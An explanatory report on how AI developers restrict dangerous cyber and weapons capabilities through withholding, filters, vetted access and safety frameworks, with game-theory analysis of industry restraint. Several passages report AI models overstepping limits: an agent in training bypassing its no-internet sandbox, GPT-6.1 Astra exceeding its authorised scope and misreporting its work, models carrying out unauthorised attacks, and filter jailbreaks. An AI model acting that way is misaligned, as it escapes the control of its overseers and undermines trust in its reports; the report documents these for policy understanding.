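# How AI companies try to restrict dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities through self-regulation

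## What is being restricted, and why one company cannot do it alone

Several of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) developers withhold some of their systems' abilities from the general public because those abilities could help a person break into computer networks or build a weapon of mass destruction. For the most part, no law requires this. It is self-regulation, in which companies in an industry set their own rules and enforce them, if at all, without a legal duty to do so. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, gene synthesis firms and securities dealers did the same before AI companies did.

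The limits apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models have learned from a very large body of text, and their behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can check each request customers send. If it publishes them, the model is open-weight, which means anyone can download it, alter it and run it in private, and the developer can no longer control how it is used.

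The companies try to limit uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available tools. A chatbot gives almost no uplift by reciting a page of a microbiology textbook that is also in the library, but it may give a lot by telling a beginner why an experiment with a dangerous microbe keeps failing and what to change. The industry groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests neither showed nor ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

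A dual-use capability is one that can be used to protect or to harm, such as the ability to find software flaws. If a model finds an unnoticed flaw in a web browser's code, the browser's maintainers can use the finding to fix it, but a criminal can use it to break into computers that run the browser. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, two models that appeared in spring 2026 had this capability to a new degree: Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in old and essential software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could do much the same.

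### Four ways to restrict a capability

The bluntest method is not to release the model. This stops anyone outside the company from using it to cause harm, but it also keeps the model from people who would have used it for defence. Withholding fails if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after that first release. Withholding a model also doesn't stop another laboratory from building an equivalent.

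A developer can instead release the model and block certain requests, often with a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and stops the ones it judges dangerous. Anthropic took this approach in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, which it launched alongside the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two as identical except for the limits on Fable 5. When a request concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the article says, Fable 5 either refuses it or passes it to a less capable model, and the user gets a notice. The model still has the dangerous ability, so a person who tricks the filter (a "jailbreak") can use it. CSIS calls such constraints fallible and open to new methods of attack. Filters also block some legitimate requests,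 such as those from a hospital's security staff.

Limiting access to vetted customers is meant to solve that second problem. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had access to an earlier preview. The customer remains a weak point, because a password can be stolen, an employee can be dishonest, or the partner's own security can be poor. Each new partner raises the chance of a hack or a leak, a trade-off that *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) had already described. Small organisations that never get through the vetting also go without the defensive benefit.

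The last method keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, or trains the model afterwards to lose what it has learned. This is the only one of the four methods that can stay in place when the weights are released, which makes it attractive for open-weight models. But a user can supply the missing documents along with the question, or can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on texts of their choosing. The method also suits cyber capabilities poorly, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing a good program. Solaiman and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to eliminate misuse without losing some of the flexibility that makes a language model useful, and nothing about dual-use capabilities since then suggests that they were wrong.

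### Policies, pledges, standards and laws

These restrictions can rest on different kinds of promise. A company can drop its own policy whenever it likes. Many such policies are now safety frameworks, published documents that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In a joint pledge, such as the White House accord of September 2026, several companies publicly make the same promise, so each can call out a rival that breaks it.

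A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something, but not who has to do it. For example, the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts the work of defending a network into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover). Without a standard, two companies that both promise "strong safeguards" may mean very different things. A law also applies to companies that never volunteered, though only within the lawmaker's jurisdiction. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

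### GPT-2, 2019

The first well-known attempt to make withholding a norm in AI involved GPT-2, a model that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could write whole paragraphs that seemed close to human work by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a 124-million-parameter version and withheld the larger models, the training code and the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, the bulk production of abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing, but did not mention hacking or weapons.

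OpenAI wrote that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model, but that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Its larger aim was to get AI researchers to agree on publication norms like those long debated in biotechnology and computer security.

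In May, OpenAI adopted a method it called staged release, in which it would publish a small model, watch what people did with it, and then publish a bigger one. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it shared the larger models with outside researchers, an early and laborious form of vetted access. Under the template agreement that Solaiman and colleagues published, a partner had to report every four weeks, send any manuscript to OpenAI for safety review 30 days before submitting it, and accept unlimited liability, while OpenAI's liability was small. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was no standard way to share a model and that each agreement took detailed negotiation.

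Some of the partners' results did support the original worry. OpenAI reported in August that in one group of readers surveyed by Cornell researchers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model on four extremist ideologies and got synthetic propaganda for each.

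Other developers followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy of GPT-2, announced that he would publish it, and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In his *Addendum* on the model, he conceded that the copy might not be much good but thought it could still save someone a lot of computing in building a better one. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and as far as it knew none had released a full-size model.

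Within days, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model by adapting Grover's code and collecting a similar set of web pages. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing at about $50,000 and reported results close to the original on most test sets. They published the weights because they reasoned that many others could also rebuild the model, and that a large language model was the best tool for detecting text from another one, so withholding the weights mainly hindered defence.

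Critics had been making related points since February. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before the public or most academics could examine it, and had offered a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It argued that a single laboratory could not objectively judge the effects of its own work. It also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means that whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret until the vendor has fixed it, and then publishes it. No vendor can fix fake news, so EFF did not think any waiting period would reduce the danger.

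Researchers were divided over OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers have to consider how what they publish could be misused. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that the staged release had done little in GPT-2's case because others could copy the work so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had adopted a staged release there, doubted that the case deserved so much fanfare.

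When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but no sign of anyone carrying it out, and they admitted that skilled groups such as state agencies would be hard to observe. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay helped, or that the danger had been small all along. It is much clearer that one laboratory could not restrict such models alone, because larger language models than GPT-2 had already come out since August. OpenAI said it was finishing its release schedule to provide a complete test case.

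### The least cautious developer

A restriction by one developer protects the public only until another offers the same capability unrestricted. Suppose a company withholds a model, and two rivals will have equally capable models after four months and nine months. If the faster rival sells its model without limits, the protection lasts four months, no matter how long the first company withholds its own or how careful the slower rival is. With GPT-2, several groups that could have published chose not to, but the protection ended because one group did.

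The cost of copying a model also falls over time. By May 2024, anyone could train the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). OpenAI had been willing to publish that version from the start, but the cost of copying larger models is falling too, and no one can recall open weights once they are released.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to confine Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations immediately drew comparisons with 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another DeepLearning.AI article, called it a repeat of OpenAI's old tactic of advertising a model by explaining how dangerous it is. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes the evidence as much better this time, since the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. This evidence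 also weakens EFF's old objection, because a browser vendor can use a few months' head start to make repairs. According to CSIS, this is why the leading American companies first showed such models only to trusted firms and government bodies. A head start would probably help less in biology, because nobody can patch a pathogen as they can a browser, so a restriction there would have to last longer and more rivals would have to keep to it.

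Even specialists are unsure how long a head start lasts. According to most of the assessments that CSIS consulted, China already had comparable cyber models or would have them in slightly less than a year. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and that afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. The students at Brown tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with questions about the model but could not reach them.

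## Why rival companies join, and why they defect

Two companies may both prefer that neither sell a dangerous capability, yet both end up selling it. Game theorists study this problem with a simple game. In this example, two AI developers decide every three months whether to restrict a dangerous capability or release it to everyone. The numbers below are each developer's profit per three-month period, chosen arbitrarily for illustration.

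| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A releases | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the developers make the choice only once, both will release. A gets more by releasing whatever B does, with 5 instead of 3 if B restricts and 1 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true for B, so each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restricted.

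### When restraint lasts

When the developers face the choice repeatedly, a release by one today can lead its rival to release tomorrow. Suppose each follows a rule called the grim trigger, under which it restricts until the other releases and then releases permanently. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to next period's profit compared with this period's.

A developer that keeps restricting earns 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A developer that breaks the arrangement earns 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + d/(1 − d) in total. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that restraint pays if 3 is at least 5 − 4d, so it lasts only if

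d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If a rival takes k periods to notice a breach, the company that cheats earns 5 in each of those periods and 1 in each period afterwards, so the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. This means d must be at least about 0.79 when k = 3 and about 0.89 when k = 6. Outside checks, such as the reviews that nuclear operators carry out at one another's plants, help by reducing k. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that he expected voluntary joint standards to work better if outside evaluators were permanently based inside each company and could verify what it did, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

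Ordinary impatience poses little threat to restraint. A company that values profit a year away at 90% of profit today has a quarterly discount factor, d, of about 0.97, and it would keep the arrangement even if it could hide a breach for six years. But d also depends on the chance that there will be no next period, because one developer has pulled so far ahead that retaliation no longer matters. If that chance is one in four each quarter, d drops to about 0.73, and a breach becomes profitable if it stays hidden for nine months. Some people in the industry think such a moment may be close. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's view that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

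The game has only two developers, but the industry has more, and a company that retaliates by releasing a capability hurts the rivals that kept the agreement as well as the one that broke it. It also hurts the public, whose losses are not in the table. A company might well refuse to carry out such a threat, and its rivals may guess this. The payoffs also change over time. If a breakthrough raises the reward for releasing alone from 5 to 9, the minimum d rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Real breaches are often partial, as when a company quietly loosens a filter, and under the grim trigger one false alarm would end the arrangement permanently. Even with a high d, both developers will keep releasing if each expects the other to, because neither gains by restricting alone.

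### What a company gains by joining

Some benefits of restraint, such as protecting the industry's shared reputation, could raise its payoff above the 3 in the table. The public and politicians don't always distinguish one AI company from another, so an accident at one can harm them all. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that came to light between July and September 2026. Amodei cited a rival's accident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as one of two reasons for asking the whole industry to slow down, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). But a careless company benefits from the industry's good reputation as much as a careful one does, so shared reputation better explains why companies would want a scheme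 to exist than why any of them would contribute to it.

Fear of regulation gives companies another reason to join. A working voluntary scheme may persuade lawmakers not to act, or may become the template when they do. This motive depends on companies believing that a law might come. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. A company that has already paid for safeguards may want a law because it would make rivals pay for them too. Critics suspect such companies of wanting to burden smaller competitors.

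Customers can also reward restraint, but their demand supports reliable behaviour more than restrictions on weapons and hacking. A bank that lets an AI agent work in its systems wants it to do only what the bank has authorised. The bank has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to make a pathogen. A security firm may prefer a supplier with looser limits if a filter keeps blocking its legitimate requests.

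Staff pressure may be the most direct of these motives, because researchers who can build frontier models are scarce and can change employers. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he claimed, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The commentator thezvi, who quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices it wants to hear about, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters in recruiting. The evidence is also Amodei's own account, and he didn't name the companies or the practices. Staff can also put pressure on their own employer. Infobae reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September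 2026, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives.

### Clubs, and who wants to join them

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), a book about the environmental management standard ISO 14001, the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski explain why firms join voluntary schemes by treating each scheme as a club. Members accept costs that the law does not impose, and the public benefits as a by-product. In return, members get exclusive benefits, chiefly the right to use the club's good name with customers and regulators. Members can share the name without using it up, and because the club can deny it to outsiders, firms have a reason to join and accept the costs.

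A club can fail because too few firms join or because members join and then shirk. Strict rules, audits and penalties stop shirking and make the club's name more valuable, but they also make membership more demanding and may keep firms away. Lenient rules attract members, but the club's name soon means little. For AI companies, this implies that a pledge open to anyone who signs it offers a weak reason to make real sacrifices, since the public learns almost nothing from a signature.

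The companies that most want to be members may also be the ones that deserve it least, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a careless company with a poor reputation but only 3 to a careful company that people already trust. The paperwork costs each of them 1, and the careless company would have to spend another 15 to build the safeguards the careful one already has. If nobody checks, the careless company joins without building them and gains 9, while the careful company gains 2. As outsiders learn that careless companies belong, membership loses value, and the careful company leaves once membership is worth less to it than the paperwork costs. If auditors do check, the careless company would have to spend 16 on a membership worth 10, so it stays out.

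Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash's *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) looked for this pattern in four American trade association schemes, including the chemical industry's Responsible Care. It found that a scheme could attract an industry's more polluting firms unless it had explicit penalties such as expulsion. The study was possible because American factories have to report their toxic releases. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how often an AI company's filters fail, so a careless member of an AI scheme would be harder to spot.

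thezvi has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei would like the law to require. He finds the existing reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google revealing, even embarrassing for the companies, but does not know how to specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too if they chose.

### Promises that depend on rivals

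The grim trigger is a conditional promise, and AI companies have begun to add their own conditions to their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The original version said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Neither promise depended on what other companies did.

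Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company expects to do whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
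- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of this obliges Anthropic to delay if it is level with its rivals and one of them is careless. Anthropic must also judge for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

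These commitments are narrower than some coverage suggested. "Highly capable" refers to AI that could greatly speed up research, and Anthropic's working test in February was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The policy treats weapons separately. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its safeguard classifiers and other protections, whatever its rivals do. For new kinds of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, Anthropic's plans fall further short of what it recommends for every developer. It recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses.

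In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in circumstances the appendix did not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July, keeps this wording, under which the company "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer but does not promise to do so. The policy's changelog presents the addition as mostly a clarification.

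A year earlier, OpenAI had written a condition into its framework, announcing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics picked out the clause at once. The clause had little practical effect at the time because, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, even the company's most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity without any safeguards. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, "critical" for cybersecurity,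 so the clause now applies to safeguards that are needed.

OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival does something that outsiders can see, which is close to the grim trigger with a milder punishment. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors takes effect only after Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. If two developers both adopted Anthropic's wording and each waited for proof of the other's caution, neither promise would take effect, even if both were willing to hold back. Anthropic says it intends to publish evidence of its own precautions, which is the obvious way out of that deadlock.

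Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if it stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least cautious developers would set the pace and careful companies could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The game partly supports this argument. If one developer restricts unconditionally, its rival can earn 5 in every period and has no reason ever to restrict. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change, adds that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. On this view, the new text is more honest about how firm the commitments are.

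Critics reply that people had relied on the old promise. A commenter under the same post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic could not. The timing strengthens their complaint, because Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to. It conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

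The argument for conditions is strongest where restraint means halting the development of a whole model, because a long pause could leave a company unable to compete without making the world much safer. It is much weaker for filters on weapons questions, because a filter burdens a company far less than a pause and still stops its own customers from getting help, even if a rival has no filter. OpenAI's clause is open to abuse because any company can argue that removing one safeguard adds little risk once a competitor offers the same help. If several companies reason that way, they can all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful one.

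### Restraint that cost something

Rivals learn more from a company's willingness to give up money or time than from its policy text. The 2026 case most relevant to hacking is Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see the limited preview in April and the wider release in June, but Amodei's statement is the only evidence for the February date and the size of the lost lead.

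On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. The reasons for the decision rest on OpenAI's internal tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which press accounts did not identify.

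Some outside evidence suggests that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar tendency. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This does not confirm what OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The shelved release is weaker evidence than it looks that OpenAI would restrict dangerous capabilities. OpenAI held the model back because it exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done, faults that paying customers would mind. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its use, despite its critical rating for cybersecurity. The delay suggests that the company will hold back an unreliable product, but it doesn't show whether the company would give up a reliable one because someone else might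 misuse it.

OpenAI also paused some work on unreleased models. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access bypassed its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. According to Mint, OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

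Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of data. The announcement came in an essay by the company's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that a model's usefulness for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and testing. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) puts the delay at six weeks or more and reports that it is meant to improve protection of the weights and alignment with human values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he also said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

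Some headlines conflated this with a separate measure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some advanced models, and Tech Trenches adds that the pause would last until the company's misuse classifiers improved. This pause is the part of the announcement closest to withholding a dangerous capability. Anthropic continued to release other products, and had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

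Mathur reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. A company three months ahead of a rival would lose almost half its lead in a six-week delay. But outsiders cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The figures of more than 18,000 security flaws fixed and more than 100 additional staff moved to safety work also come from the company.

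The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's stock market prospectus of 26 October, which, according to Tech Trenches, disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches, a sceptical source, believes that Anthropic changed its plans in some way. The filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it in his essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by then the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as allies. Anthropic therefore needed to repair its reputation as well as secure its model.

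Investors did not seem to treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic had listed on 19 November in a share sale that raised $81 billion, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. If investors do reward caution, the delay reveals little about what Anthropic would sacrifice, but its rivals also have less to fear from copying it. Infobae observed that in September the company had committed to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators in, and had left slowing down to agreements with others. Two months later, it delayed a model without waiting for anyone else to agree.

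## How a company decides that a capability is too dangerous to release

Most large AI developers use roughly the same process to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They imagine how someone could cause a catastrophe with a model's help (a threat model), define the ability that would make it possible (a capability threshold) and test for that ability. If the model has it, they judge whether their safeguards reduce the danger enough, and then decide whether to release the model. The company itself makes the judgement at every stage, and it usually has a financial interest in the outcome.

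Much of the public guidance on this procedure comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), safety frameworks are most useful for dangers with four features: the model adds to the danger already posed by existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible way for it to happen, and it could be sudden or irreversible. The members broadly agree that these dangers include CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

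### From an imagined attack to a threshold

A threat model for a cyberattack starts with a severe outcome and works backwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) suggests looking for worst cases in past attacks such as NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017. The developer then writes out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps the attacker must complete, and states the skills, tools and money it assumes the attacker has.

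The aim is to find the attacker's bottleneck. For example, a gang may write convincing phishing emails but be unable to find new flaws in well-defended software. A model that finds such flaws would remove the gang's main obstacle, while better emails would change little. The developer should therefore test for the ability to find flaws and apply its strongest safeguards to it. The Forum also wants companies to update their threat models as attackers change their methods.

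Few companies publish detailed reasoning about which capabilities are too dangerous to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks and found that only Meta and xAI set out concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways to harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model attacks a fully patched company network from start to finish without human help, for example to demand a ransom. None of the 12 published an estimate of how likely its scenarios were.

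A company could set its threshold in several ways. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure, but a model that took more compute is not always more dangerous. A company could try to estimate the risk directly, but AI developers lack the kind of failure records that nuclear engineers use for such estimates. Most developers therefore base the threshold on a description of a dangerous ability. Meta describes a dangerous outcome and asks whether its model would make that outcome possible.

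The table summarizes the thresholds of six companies. The cyber column follows the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 comparison, except for xAI, which is not a member. The CBRN column follows the companies' own frameworks, using the 2025 editions for all except Anthropic.

| Company | Cyber threshold | CBRN threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: without human intervention, finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | High: helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
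| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2: significantly helps make new types that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale |
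| Meta | Takes over a company network that follows best practice; finds and exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them; or causes widespread economic damage through fraud | Spreads known chemical or biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, or high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people |
| xAI | No specific capability threshold in its August 2025 framework | No specific capability threshold in its August 2025 framework |
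| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Gives a non-expert material uplift that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon |

xAI did have specific thresholds in a draft of its framework, but removed them from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

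OpenAI's entries may soon be out of date too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for cyber offence and CBRN.

### How two companies can disagree about one model

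Suppose a model can take over an ordinary company network from start to finish, but only by using flaws that are already public. OpenAI could rate it High, because its definition of that level covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The model would not meet Amazon's threshold, which requires new flaws, and probably not Meta's, which requires a fully patched network, where the known flaws are already fixed. Google DeepMind's decision would depend on how much extra harm it expected and how much harm it counts as severe.

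Companies with identical thresholds could still disagree about what counts as "material" uplift, the term Amazon uses, or "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, the terms others use. If a model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous procedure from 2% to 4%, it has doubled their success rate, but only two more people in every 100 succeed. One company could call this material and another negligible without either misreading its policy. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement and that this makes safety standards hard to compare across companies. It suggests that a consensus on "significant" uplift may be useful, but does not propose one.

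Whether a company judges a capability too dangerous also depends on what it compares the model with. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model raises novices' success rate by at least five percentage points. Without AI, 10% of novices succeed, and each of five successive models adds four points. If the company compares each model with the best tool already available, none of them reaches the threshold, although 30% of novices succeed with the fifth. If it compares each model with the original 10%, the second model crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual increase "risk creep". It also sees a drawback in a fixed baseline, since a company may have to hold back a model when rivals already offer something similar with weaker safeguards.

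In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model without safeguards. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with existing tools, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models. If the baseline is existing tools, a careless developer that releases a dangerous model can make other companies' models look safer, because those models then add less to what is already available.

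### How far the Forum makes thresholds comparable

The Forum's two reports give outsiders a common vocabulary. The June 2025 report distinguishes between an "enabling capability threshold", which a model reaches if it could cause extreme harm when released without extra safeguards, and an "acceptable deployment threshold", which it reaches if the safeguards have made it safe enough. A company can therefore consider a model dangerous without safeguards and still release it with them, without contradicting itself.

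The February 2026 report compares the members' cyber thresholds and finds that they converge on two kinds of model, those that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and those that carry out whole attacks on their own. Nearly every company also treats a model's ability to find zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, as a major step up in capability. But the frameworks focus mostly on low-skilled attackers and contain little about the best-resourced ones, such as state hacking groups, which the Forum thinks may be able to do the most harm.

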